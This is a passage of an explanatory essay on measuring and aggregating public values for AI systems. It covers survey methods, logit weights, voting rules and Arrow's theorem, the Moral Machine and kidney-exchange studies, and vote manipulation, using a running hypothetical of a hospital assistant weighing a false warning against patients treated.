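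Nobody has to pay in this exercise, so the cleaner and the lawyer have an equal say as long as the hospital averages their answers. Respondents also have to judge what should happen to other people, which is closer to what a citizen does. Scope is still a problem, though, because the calculation assumes that a thousand lies are twice as bad as five hundred. And people who would refuse to put a price on honesty may also refuse to say how many patients it is worth.

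### Spending a public budget

Participatory value evaluation asks people how to spend public money rather than their own. Participants take the place of the decision-maker. They see the options and what each would do, choose among them within a fixed limit, and explain their choices in writing. *Autonomous military systems beyond human control* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, de Vries and colleagues, 2024) reports that the Dutch government has used the method for COVID-19, transport and flood protection policies. A hospital could give every respondent the same imaginary budget to divide between honest telephone reminders, evening clinics and extra staff. A lawyer would then have no more to spend than a cleaner, and someone who thinks the hospital should pay to stop lying could spend its budget on honest reminders.

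The researchers applied the method to two military machines, a submarine that clears mines and a drone that drops bombs. Engineers, legal and ethical scholars and campaign groups helped choose the machines and the features that people could add to them. The researchers surveyed 1,980 Australians from an online panel between March and May 2023 and weighted the answers to match the population by age, gender and education. They set a cost for each feature with the help of experts, and the budget covered at most about a quarter of what was available.

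Before the design tasks, participants answered a direct question about autonomous systems that can detect and strike a target. Fifty-four percent supported developing them and 33% did not, though most opponents made an exception for systems that do this better than humans.

For the submarine, participants could pay for more human control, better sensors, more Australian parts or more batteries. By default, it would detonate a mine on its own if its confidence was 99%. Of the participants, 31% left it fully autonomous, 61% chose to require human permission only when its confidence was lower than that, and 7% chose to require permission every time.

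The drone came with a record of hitting the intended target in 98% of cases, and participants could add any of seven features that they could afford:

| Feature added to the drone | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Video recordings of bombings | 40% |
| Emergency communication system | 39% |
| Extra battery power | 32% |
| Human-assisted decision making | 28% |
| Geographical restriction | 26% |
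| Attachment for spreading seeds | 18% |
| Swarm mode | 10% |

The researchers also used statistics to group participants who had made similar choices. In the largest group, with 58% of participants, nobody paid for human-assisted decision making in the drone, although 30% of that group had said they did not support autonomous systems. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues conclude that the public's views on human control are more varied than answers to the direct question suggest, and that people also care about whether a system is reliable and whether anyone can check what it did. Many participants wrote that human control mattered more where bombs might fall on people than deep under water.

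The researchers had included video recordings to represent accountability, but participants rarely mentioned accountability in their written reasons. They more often wanted the recordings to settle disputes about what the drone had hit, or to improve the drone. If the researchers had looked only at the choices, they would have attributed the wrong value to many participants.

The survey still has some of the earlier problems. Participants could improve the drone but could not use the design task to reject it, so those who left out human control may have objected to the drone itself. In the submarine task, 9% of participants added almost nothing. The researchers suggest that these people had trouble with the sliders, did not want the features or were not taking the survey seriously, but some may have been protesting.

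The percentages can't be used as ethical weights either, because a feature may be popular only because it is cheap. More than 28% of people might have chosen human-assisted decision making if it had cost less. To get a number for a goal function, researchers would have to vary the options' costs and effects and see how people's choices change.

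## How do choices and rankings give ethical weights?

The hospital could use a choice experiment to ask about lies and patients directly, without mentioning money:

"Under plan A, the assistant sends false warnings and 850 of every 1,000 patients get treated in time. Under plan B, it sends no false warnings and 830 get treated in time. Which plan should the hospital adopt?"

The hospital learns little from a single answer. But if it asks many people and varies the number of patients, it can see how many patients it takes before people accept the lie.

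### From choices to weights

Economists usually analyse such answers with the random utility model, which assumes that each option has a score for the respondent:

*U* = *V* + *ε*

*V* is a weighted sum of the attributes in the question, like the hospital's formula. *ε* is everything else that affects the answer, such as features the question left out, the respondent's personal views and carelessness. Respondents choose the option with the highest *U*. Researchers can't observe *ε*, so they can only estimate how likely each choice is.

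If *ε* varies independently from option to option and follows a particular bell-like curve (the Gumbel distribution), the probability of choosing option A is

P(A) = e^(V_A) / (e^(V_A) + e^(V_B) + …)

with one term in the denominator for each option on offer. This is the logit formula. For two options it gives the same S-shaped curve that the hospital fitted to the votes on its levy, with the difference between the two scores in place of the price.

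Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the hospital's survey gives a weight of +0.4 for every ten extra patients treated in time and −1.2 for a false warning. Plan A gets 20 more patients treated in time, which adds 0.8, but its false warning subtracts 1.2, so it scores 0.4 less than plan B. The formula then gives 1 / (1 + e^0.4), so about 40% of people would choose plan A.

| Extra patients treated thanks to the lie | Difference in score | Share choosing the lie |
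|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.8 | 31% |
| 20 | −0.4 | 40% |
| 30 | 0 | 50% |
| 40 | +0.4 | 60% |
| 60 | +1.2 | 77% |

The break-even point is 1.2 / 0.04 = 30 patients, which is the weight *d* that the hospital needs.

Software finds the weights by searching for the values that make the observed answers most likely. With two attributes, one can do this by hand. Suppose 40% of people accept the lie for 20 extra patients and 60% accept it for 40. The logarithm of the odds of acceptance is ln(40/60) ≈ −0.4 in the first case and ln(60/40) ≈ +0.4 in the second. Twenty more patients raise the log odds by 0.8, so each patient has a weight of 0.04. The first 20 patients therefore also add 0.8, and since the lie and those patients together give −0.4, the lie has a weight of −1.2.

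As with the dollar weights, only the ratio between the weights matters. If respondents answered more carelessly, their choices would move closer to 50–50 and both weights would shrink by the same factor, perhaps to +0.2 and −0.6, but the break-even point would still be 30. So a group with smaller weights than another may have the same values but have answered less carefully.

The 40% is also ambiguous. It might mean that everyone is torn and would choose the lie four times out of ten. Or people might have firm but different break-even points, with 40% of them below 20 patients. Researchers can try to tell these apart by asking each person several questions and fitting a model that lets the weights differ between people. (Someone who would reject the lie for any number of patients has no break-even point, and a weighted sum can't represent that view.)

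### Pairs and rankings

Researchers can also compare whole options without splitting them into attributes. The Bradley–Terry model gives each option *i* a strength *sᵢ* and assumes that

P(*i* preferred to *j*) = *sᵢ* / (*sᵢ* + *sⱼ*)

If 77% of people prefer announced overbooking to plain reminders, overbooking is about 3.3 times as strong (77/23). This is the logit formula for two options, with strength *s* = e^V. The hospital could rank its three measures from such votes. But it couldn't work out from the strengths how much of overbooking's lead comes from the extra patients, so it couldn't score a fourth measure that nobody had voted on.

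If people put all three measures in order, researchers usually treat the ranking as a series of first choices. The respondent picks a favourite from the three, then a favourite from the two that remain. On the invented weights, announced overbooking and the false warning both have a strength of 3.32, and plain reminders have a strength of 1. The probability that someone ranks overbooking first, the false warning second and plain reminders last is therefore

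3.32/7.64 × 3.32/4.32 ≈ 0.43 × 0.77 ≈ 0.33

A ranking of three options gives as much information as two choices, and a ranking of ten gives as much as nine choices, if people choose every place as carefully as the first. People probably take less care over the lower places in a long list.

The logit formula also implies that the odds between two options never depend on which other options are available, a property economists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives. With the three measures, the formula predicts that about 43% of people would choose overbooking and 43% the false warning. If the hospital adds a fourth option, the same false warning sent by letter, the formula predicts about 30% for each false warning and 30% for overbooking. Total support for lying therefore rises from 43% to 61%. It seems more likely that people who accept the lie would divide between text and letter,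 and that support for overbooking would stay the same. Surveys that offer only two options at a time largely avoid this problem.

### When two surveys disagree

The money survey gave the deception a weight of 20 patients, and the choice survey gave it 30. The assistant lies if the weight is 20, because the false warning then scores 860 − 20 = 840 and announced overbooking scores 830. If the weight is 30, the false warning scores 860 − 30 = 830, so the two options tie.

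At least one of the surveys has therefore failed to measure the exchange rate the hospital wants, but the disagreement alone doesn't show which. The hospital should first check whether the gap is larger than chance differences between the samples could produce. If it is, there may be an ordinary explanation. If people would pay only $31 for thirty extra patients, rather than three times what they would pay for ten, the two results are consistent. Income could also explain the gap, because richer people have more influence on the results of the money survey but not the choice survey.

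If neither explanation holds up, people may have had no fixed exchange rate before the researchers asked, and may have worked one out from whatever the question drew their attention to. The hospital would then have a range of 20 to 30 and no good reason to pick a number inside it. That would be harmless if the assistant did the same thing across the whole range, but here it lies everywhere except at the very top. (If the surveys had agreed, that would be some reassurance but not proof, since both ask about hypothetical cases and could be wrong in the same direction.)

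### Four ways to ask

Most surveys about AI ethics ask about principles, not about described plans, and they use several kinds of question:

| Format | What the hospital might ask |
|---|---|
| Rating | How important is honesty, from 1 to 5? |
| Pairwise | Which is more important, honesty or privacy? |
| Ranking | Put honesty, privacy, timely treatment and short waits in order. |
| Best-worst | Which of these is the most important, and which the least? |

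Ratings are quick, but people can rate every attribute as important, so ratings are more useful for finding out which attributes matter than how much each one matters. In an earlier study, Gros and colleagues described traffic situations to 100 people, such as an empty vehicle with failed brakes heading for two pedestrians, and asked how relevant each listed attribute was to the vehicle's decision. Participants could also add attributes, and some proposed environmental harm, which the researchers included in their later choice experiment.

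Pairwise questions force people to choose, but the number of pairs grows quickly, and eleven principles already make 55. In a best-worst survey, people see a few items at a time and pick only the top and the bottom. With five items, those two picks settle seven of the ten comparisons. *User-driven prioritization of ethical principles for artificial intelligence systems* (Fernholz, Ermakova and colleagues, 2024) used eleven sets of five to cover all 55 pairs twice. Fernholz and colleagues prefer this format to ratings partly because people use rating scales differently, which can distort comparisons between countries.

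Still, some item has to come last in a best-worst survey, even if people consider every item essential. Asking only about principles also can't produce a weight like *d* in any of the four formats; the options have to include quantities. Someone may well think honesty is more important than timely treatment without having any idea how many patients' timely treatment honesty is worth.

### Weights for automated vehicles

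Gros and colleagues recruited 89 participants on a Dutch campus for their choice experiment. About 78% were students, and 80% were under 25. Two failed the attention checks, which left 87.

Each of the six attributes had four levels. Physical harm, for example, ranged from no harm through minor and serious injury to death. That makes 4,096 possible outcomes and over eight million pairs, so the researchers used software to generate 30 informative pairs. Each participant saw 24 of them and, for each pair, chose one of the two outcomes of a vehicle's action or neither.

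The researchers asked people to choose either between two severe outcomes (serious injury or death) or between two mild ones (minor injury or none). They expected that people choosing between a severe outcome and a mild one would avoid the severe one whatever else differed, so their answers would show almost nothing about the other five attributes. The researchers estimated one set of weights from 837 choices between severe outcomes and another from 1,251 choices between mild ones. The resulting goal function always ranks a mild outcome above a severe one, and uses the weights only to compare outcomes of the same kind.

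This is a sensible way to learn about the weaker attributes, but the most important part of the function then depends on the pilot study and the researchers' expectations. For instance, participants could not say that they would rather see a reckless adult seriously injured than a child suffer a bruise and severe trauma.

| Difference between two outcomes | Weight, severe harm | Weight, mild harm |
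|---|---|---|
| Death instead of serious injury | −1.15 | not asked |
| Minor injury instead of none | not asked | −1.12 |
| The person harmed bears no responsibility for the danger | −1.90 | −0.72 |
| The person harmed has lived little of their life | −1.30 | −0.80 |
| The vehicle severely breaks the law | −1.87 | −0.99 |
| High environmental damage | −0.60 | −1.00 |

(The physical harm figures are differences between two reported weights. The others compare with the first level of the attribute, such as a fully legal action.)

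Respondents may have answered one kind of question more carelessly than the other, so comparing ratios of weights is safer than comparing the weights across a row. The ratios still differ. In the severe cases, high environmental damage counts for less than a third as much as harming someone who bears no responsibility, but in the mild cases it counts for more than that harm.

Severe psychological trauma had a weight of −1.54 in the severe cases and −1.99 in the mild ones. Gros and colleagues suggest that people pay more attention to avoidable suffering when nobody is badly hurt. But the researchers gave every severe outcome either moderate distress or severe trauma, because pilot participants found it unrealistic for someone to die without much distress to anyone. Only the gap between those two levels, about 0.55, could affect a choice between severe outcomes, so comparing −1.54 with −1.99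 doesn't mean much.

The weights also have the disturbing implication that, if everything else were equal, a vehicle using them would obey the law and kill someone rather than break the law severely and seriously injure them. A severe breach of the law lowers an option's score by 1.87, while a death instead of a serious injury lowers it by 1.15.

This result probably reflects unreliable individual weights rather than what the participants wanted. All of them said a vehicle should always take physical harm into account, while 13% said the same of legality and 21% said a vehicle should never take legality into account. Many of the estimated weights were so strongly correlated that the data could hardly separate them. The model also adds the attributes up without letting one change the importance of another, but some participants said a person's responsibility mattered less to them if the person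 was a child.

To test how well the models predicted choices, the researchers first simplified each one from more than 20 parameters to about 14. They then repeatedly estimated the weights from four-fifths of the choices and predicted the remaining fifth. The simpler models were right 63.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing between two options. This figure doesn't measure the accuracy of the fuller models, which produced the weights in the table.

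Better weights might not raise the accuracy much, because participants disagreed. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.29. If people split 60–40 on a question, no single prediction for everyone can be right more than 60% of the time. A fairer test would compare the model with a forecast that gives the majority's answer to each question. If that forecast were right only 65% of the time, the model's 63.8% would be an excellent result.

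Participants also doubted some of the values behind their own choices. Many questioned whether a vehicle should consider a person's age, which German rules forbid, yet age clearly affected their choices. Gros and colleagues plan to show people the vehicle's decisions in simulations, along with the reasons for them, and ask whether they find the decisions acceptable. That would be a good way to catch results like the one about death and the law.

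### Which principles people put first

In the best-worst survey, Fernholz and colleagues asked 225 people in Germany, more than half of them students, about eleven statements on AI. Each participant considered one of four settings (recruitment, predictive policing, self-driving vehicles or hospital robots). A statement's score was the number of times people called it most important minus the number of times they called it least important. Human safety scored highest (373 minus 56), followed by security against attacks and then fairness. The statement that users should know when an AI system is in use scored lowest overall (64 minus 652) and in each of the four settings.

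Some priorities depended on the setting. Human control over the system's decisions ranked fourth for policing but tenth for self-driving vehicles, where it would arguably defeat the purpose of automation. The wording of the principle also mattered. The four statements about transparency ranked fifth, sixth, ninth and eleventh, so the survey doesn't provide a single measure of how much people value transparency.

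*The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (Carroll, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports a choice experiment with 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia. Participants imagined being a patient, a loan applicant or a student dealing with an AI system. In each of eleven questions, they chose between two systems, each described by four of eleven ethical principles.

Privacy had the largest average weight (0.23), followed by justice and fairness (0.18) and transparency (0.16). Sustainability and solidarity came last. But these weights are small. The logit formula predicts that if two systems differed only in that one offered privacy and the other solidarity, just 56% of people would choose the one offering privacy.

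The averages conceal large differences between people. Carroll and colleagues sorted participants into four groups by their pattern of choices:

| Group | Share of participants | Weight of privacy | Weight of avoiding harm | Weight of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethically disengaged | 47% | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Balanced moderates | 32% | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Privacy-centric | 13% | 1.57 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
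| Safety-conscious | 8% | 0.67 | 2.08 | 0.71 |

Responsibility was the only principle that clearly affected the largest group's choices, so the researchers suggest that this group trusts institutions to oversee AI. That is possible, but people who click at random would also have weights near zero. Chinese participants were the most likely to be in this group, and they came from a different survey panel than everyone else.

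Carelessness can't explain all the differences between countries, though. It would shrink every weight by the same factor and leave their ratios unchanged, but privacy counted for about half as much as justice in China and for more in the whole sample. The weights also varied by setting. Avoiding harm became more important for medical systems, and justice and fairness came first for loans.

Privacy finished only seventh in the German survey, which seems to contradict this one. Part of the reason may be how the researchers divided up the principles. Carroll and colleagues included keeping user data secure in their description of privacy, while Fernholz and colleagues had a separate statement about security, which finished second.

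Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers of a health system could give sustainability and solidarity a lower priority. The researchers asked people which system they would prefer to use, so this may be good advice for attracting users. But those two principles mostly benefit people other than the user, and the same respondents might rank them higher if asked what a hospital ought to do.

### Where the public and practitioners differ

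The people who build AI systems may have different priorities from the people who live with them. In *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022) surveyed a representative sample of the US public (516 people), online crowdworkers (607) and AI practitioners (140), counting only those who passed attention checks.

First, members of the public and practitioners each picked the five values they considered most important from a list of twelve. Among the public, 76% picked safety, and over 60% picked each of performance, privacy and accountability. Practitioners picked safety and performance less often than the public did, and fairness, inclusiveness, dignity and solidarity more often.

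Participants then rated how important some of these values were in particular settings, such as medical diagnosis or film recommendations. Practitioners gave most of them lower ratings than the public did. They rated even fairness lower after the researchers adjusted for politics, gender and other characteristics, although they had picked it more often than the public did in the first task. The two tasks therefore suggest opposite answers about which group cares more about fairness. These answers could both be right if practitioners are less concerned about ethical values overall but rank fairness higher among them.

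In the last task, respondents chose between values. All three groups put safety ahead of both autonomy and transparency, and most people put privacy ahead of both performance and fairness. The public was almost evenly split between fairness and performance, while practitioners leaned more towards fairness. Politics may explain much of this difference, because liberals were more likely to favour fairness and 52% of the practitioners called themselves liberal, compared with 26% of the public. When the researchers controlled for characteristics such as politics, the practitioners' answers to this question no longer differed clearly from the public's.

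Most of the practitioners answered an open call on Twitter, and the rest worked at one large technology company, so other developers may think differently. Jakesch and colleagues suggest that guidelines could require developers to justify a decision that goes against values most people share, but they don't want survey results to determine what developers do.

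## How do many people's votes become one rule for a machine?

The hospital could also put its three measures to a vote. *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2020) points out that anyone who wants an AI system to follow society's views must first decide whose views count (standing), how to measure them (measurement), and how to combine them (aggregation).

Standing, meaning whose preferences count, can settle the result before anyone votes. Baum gives the example of an automated vehicle's speed. The occupants gain from driving faster, while everyone else bears most of the extra pollution, and he cites a study in which programming alone changed a vehicle's energy efficiency by 13%. If the vehicle learns only from its occupants, nobody else has a say. Children are a harder case, since about a quarter of the world's people are under 15. People who are not yet born can't vote.

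Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how much less people value the future than the present. Estimated discount rates ranged from −6%, which means caring more about the future, to infinity, which means not caring about it at all. Some of this variation came from what people were valuing, such as money or health, but much of it came from how the studies measured it. The hospital has the same problem on a smaller scale, since one survey gave a weight of 20 and another gave 30.

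Designers can't hand these decisions to the voters or the machine, because some procedure has to exist before the first vote. Women in the United States first got the vote when men voted to give it to them. So designers who hold a vote to avoid imposing their own values still impose some of them. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, argue similarly that combining people's views only moves the moral judgement somewhere else, often out of sight. (That is Kevin Baum. The three decisions are Seth Baum's.)

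### One set of ballots, three winners

Suppose 100 people rank the hospital's measures:

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | False warnings | Overbooking | Plain reminders |
| 35 | Plain reminders | Overbooking | False warnings |
| 25 | Overbooking | Plain reminders | False warnings |

Four common counting rules give three different winners:

| Rule | Count | Winner |
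|---|---|---|
| Plurality: the most first choices wins | False warnings 40, plain reminders 35, overbooking 25 | False warnings |
| Runoff: the top two go to a second round | Plain reminders 60, false warnings 40 | Plain reminders |
| Pairwise majority: the winner beats each rival head to head | Overbooking beats false warnings 60–40 and plain reminders 65–35 | Overbooking |
| Borda count: two points for a first choice, one for a second | Overbooking 125, plain reminders 95, false warnings 80 | Overbooking |

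Plurality picks false warnings, which 60 of the 100 voters like least. The runoff drops overbooking in the first round, even though it would beat either rival head-to-head. The other two rules choose overbooking, a compromise that few people rank first and nobody ranks last. That seems the best choice here, but a defender of plurality could answer that more people rank false warnings first than any other measure.

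### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Pairwise majority doesn't always produce a winner, though it looks like the fairest of the four rules. Suppose the 35 supporters of plain reminders hate waiting so much that they would rather get a false warning than sit in an overbooked clinic. Then 75 people prefer false warnings to overbooking, 65 prefer overbooking to plain reminders, and 60 prefer plain reminders to false warnings. Whatever the assistant does, a majority would rather it did something else. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785.

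In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow, who later co-chaired the NOAA panel, proved that the trouble goes beyond any one rule. He considered rules that turn people's rankings into a single ranking for the group, whatever rankings people happen to have, and asked for three things:

- If everyone ranks one option above another, the group does too.
- The group's order of two options depends only on how people order those two.
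- There is no dictator, a person whose preferences always become the group's.

With three or more options, no rule can do all three. Plurality, for example, fails the second condition. On the original ballots, false warnings lead plain reminders 40–35. If the 25 supporters of overbooking came to dislike it and moved it to the bottom, plain reminders would lead 60–40, although nobody had changed their mind about which of those two is better. (The logit formula's independence property has the same name in economics, but it concerns the odds of individual choices, not a group's ranking.)

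Arrow's theorem rules out a counting rule that works well for every possible set of ballots, but some sets cause no trouble. The hospital's measures fall on a line from the most honest to the most effective, with overbooking in the middle. If everyone prefers the options closer to their own favourite on such a line, majority preferences can't form a cycle. The original ballots fit this pattern. The changed ones don't, because 35 people put overbooking last.

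The theorem also applies only to rankings. A rule that considers how strongly people feel could avoid its result, but someone would then have to compare the strength of different people's feelings.

### Forty million choices between crashes

The best-known collection of votes on machine ethics comes from the Moral Machine, a website where people judge crashes. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions by over 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

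Each screen shows an automated vehicle whose brakes have failed and two possible outcomes, one if it stays on course and one if it swerves. The user clicks on the outcome they prefer, and each session has 13 dilemmas. The site varies nine factors: humans or pets, more lives or fewer, young or old, men or women, fit or less fit, high or low social status, passengers or pedestrians, legal crossing or jaywalking, and swerving or staying on course. Users can only choose between the two outcomes, so they can't say that the vehicle should ignore age or status.

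For each factor, the researchers calculated how much more likely people were to spare one kind of character than the other. The difference between young and old was 0.49, so people choosing between the two spared the young about three times in four. Only the preferences for sparing humans over animals and for sparing more lives were about as strong. Preferences for sparing women and pedestrians were weak.

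About 490,000 users also gave their age, education, gender, income, and political and religious views. None of these traits reversed any preference on average. Preferences varied more between countries. The researchers grouped 130 countries by their preferences and found three clusters, including a Western one and an Eastern one, that differed substantially in the strength of some preferences.

Awad and colleagues don't think policymakers have to follow these results. They note that the German rule against considering age conflicts with one of the strongest preferences in the data, and conclude that a government with such a rule should be ready to defend it when a vehicle kills a child.

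The voters also had no say in which factors the scenarios included. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, point out that race and ethnicity were left out. Including them might have taught vehicles the public's prejudices, but leaving them out was an ethical choice by the survey's designers. In these critics' view, the resulting picture of a culture's values is neither accurate nor ethically justified.

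### How a model votes for someone

There is no time to hold a vote when a vehicle's brakes fail, and people can't vote in advance on every possible crash. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) instead built a model of each voter to predict how that person would vote. They used 18,254,285 choices that 1,303,778 people had made on the Moral Machine.

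They described each outcome with 23 numbers, such as how many girls or male athletes would die and whether they were crossing legally. They then estimated weights as in the hospital's choice survey, but separately for each voter and with a normal curve in place of the Gumbel one. If *β* is a voter's list of weights and *x* and *y* are the features of two outcomes, then

P(the voter prefers *x* to *y*) = Φ(*β*·*x* − *β*·*y*)

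where *β*·*x* is the weighted sum of the features and Φ is the S-shaped curve that gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value.

The model assigns weights to features rather than to particular crashes, so it can predict a person's vote on a crash they never saw. Suppose Ana has answered the hospital's questions about other plans, and her weights are +0.05 for each extra patient treated in time and −1.5 for a false warning. The hospital then considers a harsher false warning that would get 880 patients treated, 50 more than overbooking. For Ana, its score relative to overbooking is 50 × 0.05 − 1.5 = +1. Φ(1) is 0.84, so the predicted chance that she would vote for the harsher warning is 84%.

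Noothigattu and colleagues averaged all the voters' weights beforehand to save the vehicle time in an emergency. The vehicle scores its options with the average weights and takes the one with the highest score. The researchers didn't have to choose a voting rule, because they proved that, for a model of this kind, the option with the highest score would be a winner under plurality, the Borda count, pairwise majority and many other rules.

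This result differs from the hospital's 100 ballots, where the outcome depended entirely on the voting rule, because the theorem applies after the averaging. By then, a single set of weights plus random noise has replaced the separate voters, so the model can't represent three blocs with conflicting rankings.

The averaging can also overrule a majority. Suppose Ben has the same weights as Ana, while Carla gives each patient +0.01 and the false warning −3. Carla's model scores the harsher warning at −2.5 relative to overbooking. The harsher warning scores higher than overbooking in two of the three models, but its average score is (1 + 1 − 2.5)/3 ≈ −0.17, so the assistant announces overbooking. Carla's preference may have prevailed because she feels strongly about lying, or only because she answered more carefully, which also makes weights larger.

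Noothigattu and colleagues tested separately how well their method models individual voters and how well it combines those models. In a simulation with invented voters, models trained on 30 choices per voter picked the same winner as the voters' true weights 84.3% of the time, and 100 choices raised this to 92.4%. The real users averaged only about 14 choices each. Later work improved the predictions by letting the models learn from other voters' answers too. On the real data, the averaged model agreed with a Borda count of the individual models 98.2% of the time when there were two options and 95.1% when there were ten. Averaging therefore lost little compared with a Borda count, but this comparison doesn't test whether the individual models vote as the people would.

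People may not weigh features in this way. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 Americans about who should receive a kidney. Half of them used rules that a simple weighted sum can't capture, such as counting a feature only once it passes a certain level.

### Kidneys and food donations

Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues used survey answers more narrowly in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020). In a kidney exchange, patients with a willing but incompatible donor swap donors. The United States, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands have used algorithms to find the swaps, and American officials set priorities between patients by committee.

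The researchers first asked 100 people to name features that a kidney policy should and should not consider. Age came up most often as something to consider (80 people for, 10 against), followed by health behaviour such as drinking (53 to 5) and general health (44 to 9). The instructions had given age as an example, which probably inflated its total. Another 289 people then compared eight imaginary patients in all 28 possible pairs. A healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank won 94% of their comparisons. A healthy 70-year-old who rarely drank won 56%, and a 30-year-old who drank heavily and had skin cancer in remission won 44%.

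The researchers turned these choices into a weight for each kind of patient, but the algorithm used the weights only to break ties. It always made as many transplants as possible, even if the public would have preferred to save one young patient over two old ones, and the voters had no say in that rule.

Noothigattu and colleagues object that such weights don't measure benefit. If 90% of people would give the kidney to a young patient over an old one, it doesn't follow that saving the young patient is worth nine times as much. The objection is correct, and it would matter a great deal if the algorithm traded numbers of patients against each other. But the algorithm used the weights to break ties, where the problem did little harm. In simulations, Freedman and colleagues found that changing the weights made little difference as long as the ranking of patients stayed the same. The ranking did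 matter, mostly to patients whose blood type and donor made them hard to match.

Lee and colleagues applied the voter models to food donations in a project called WeBuildAI, which Noothigattu and colleagues describe. They worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that must decide which of several hundred organisations, such as food pantries, should get each donation. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteer drivers and charity staff, all of whom knew the work. Many of them compared as many as 100 pairs of options, and their models predicted their choices with about 90% accuracy. That is much more accurate than anyone could expect of models based on 14 clicks on a website, but a group this small and close to the work can't represent the public.

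No one seems to have put the vehicle or kidney system into service. Noothigattu and colleagues call theirs a proof of concept, and Freedman and colleagues say that doctors, policymakers and patients would have to help set the weights before any kidney exchange used them. WeBuildAI's accurate predictions don't show that the charity uses the models to direct real deliveries. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, says that AI systems built on social choice are uncommon and used mainly for research, though developers of language models have also put rules for their models to public votes.

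### Strength of feeling and outvoted minorities

A ballot that asks only for a ranking counts mild and strong preferences equally. If 60 people mildly favour false warnings and 40 are outraged by them, the 60 win a simple vote.

Quadratic voting, which the economist Glen Weyl and others have promoted, lets people show how much they care about each decision. Each person gets the same number of credits to spend across several decisions, and *n* votes on one decision cost *n*² credits, so two votes cost 4 credits and five cost 25. If the 60 people in favor of the false warnings each spend 4 credits on that decision and the 40 against each spend 25, the result is 120 votes for and 200 against.

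Because the price of each vote rises under the quadratic rule, a fanatic who spends 100 credits on a single issue gets only ten votes, instead of the 100 they would get if every vote cost one credit. Each additional vote costs about two credits more than the last, so people who care twice as much should buy roughly twice as many votes.

Some versions of quadratic voting use real money, which brings back the problem of the cleaner and the lawyer. Giving everyone equal credits avoids this, but credits measure only how much a person cares about an issue compared with the others on the ballot. Two patients may care equally about honesty, but the one who cares about nothing else will buy more votes against the lie than the one who cares deeply about every issue. People can also cheat by splitting their credits across several accounts. One account with 100 credits can buy ten votes on an issue,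 while four accounts with 25 credits each can buy twenty.

*Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) refers in its title to the problem of outvoted minorities. This problem is bigger with a machine than in a single election because a machine applies the same rule repeatedly. If 60% of people always want one thing and 40% always want another, the majority gets its way in every case rather than in 60% of them.

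One remedy is to draw a ballot at random for each decision and follow it. Every group then gets its way in proportion to its size, and nobody gains by misstating their first choice. But with the hospital's ballots, the assistant would lie on 40% of days, although 60 of the 100 voters ranked lying last. A lottery makes more sense for dividing goods such as food donations than for deciding whether to deceive people.

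Another remedy is to settle some matters before the vote. Noothigattu and colleagues would let the vehicle consult the voter models only if every technical means of avoiding the dilemma had failed and the law did not settle the matter. They hope to add ethical principles that would also apply before the vote, which would then decide only what the principles leave open. This protects a minority if someone has already written the right principle, which requires moral judgement rather than counting votes.

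### Who turned up to vote

The Moral Machine's visitors chose to take part, so they may not represent their countries. Combining millions of people's answers should cancel out much of the noise from careless ones, as Noothigattu and colleagues expect, but it can't remove a bias that most visitors share.

The number of respondents also varied widely by country. Among the 130 countries in the cluster analysis, one had 448,125 respondents and another had 101. Counting every person equally is not neutral, because it gives the first country more than 4,000 times the influence of the second. Counting every country equally isn't neutral either, since each respondent in the second country then has more than 4,000 times the influence of a respondent in the first.

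If researchers know how the sample differs from the population, they can reweight the answers. Suppose 80% of the hospital's respondents are under 40, and 60% of them accept the false warning, compared with 30% of the older respondents. Overall, 54% accept it. If only 40% of the district's adults are under 40, the reweighted figure is 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 30% = 42%, which is no longer a majority. This works only if the young people who answered resemble the young people who didn't. Inviting a random sample is therefore safer than opening a website to everyone, as long as most of those invited reply.

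### Rigging the vote

Voters can get a result they prefer by misstating their preferences. In the hospital's runoff, the 40 supporters of false warnings end up with plain reminders, their last choice. If eight of them pretended to like overbooking best, the first round would be 35 for plain reminders, 33 for overbooking and 32 for false warnings. Overbooking would then win the second round 65 to 35, a result all 40 would prefer. Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that under common conditions no voting rule can remove this incentive. But the eight would need a good idea of how everyone else will vote, which survey respondents rarely have.

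Exaggerating is an easier way to change the result. Suppose five people report that the deception should count as much as 10, 15, 20, 35 and 60 patients. The average is 28, so the assistant sends the false warning. If the last person says 160 instead, the average rises to 48 and the assistant announces overbooking. The median, or middle answer, is 20 either way. Using it removes the reward for exaggerating, but the result also doesn't reflect how strongly the last person really feels.

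Designers can do more damage than voters. Baum sorts the possible manipulations by his three decisions: designers could give standing only to allies, measure views with loaded questions, or combine the answers in a way that favours their side, as politicians do when they redraw electoral districts. He warns that designers could also search the defensible options for one that gives the result they want. A manager who wants the false warnings need only suggest plurality, which sounds reasonable. The obvious safeguard is to publish the sample, the questions and the counting rule before anyone sees the answers, and to report afterwards whether another common rule would have changed the result.

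Outsiders can interfere too. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from whoever talked to it on Twitter, and a vocal minority soon taught it obscenities. Baum thinks one vote per person might have prevented this. He also mentions that people could interfere by hacking the system, feeding it misleading data, or keeping opponents from voting.

Baum acknowledges that not every attempt to influence a vote is wrong. An ethics course and a disinformation campaign both aim to change people's answers. He argues that the vote itself can't provide a standard for telling them apart, because its result depends on which of them the designers allow.

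## Can one scale hold both outcomes and forbidden means?

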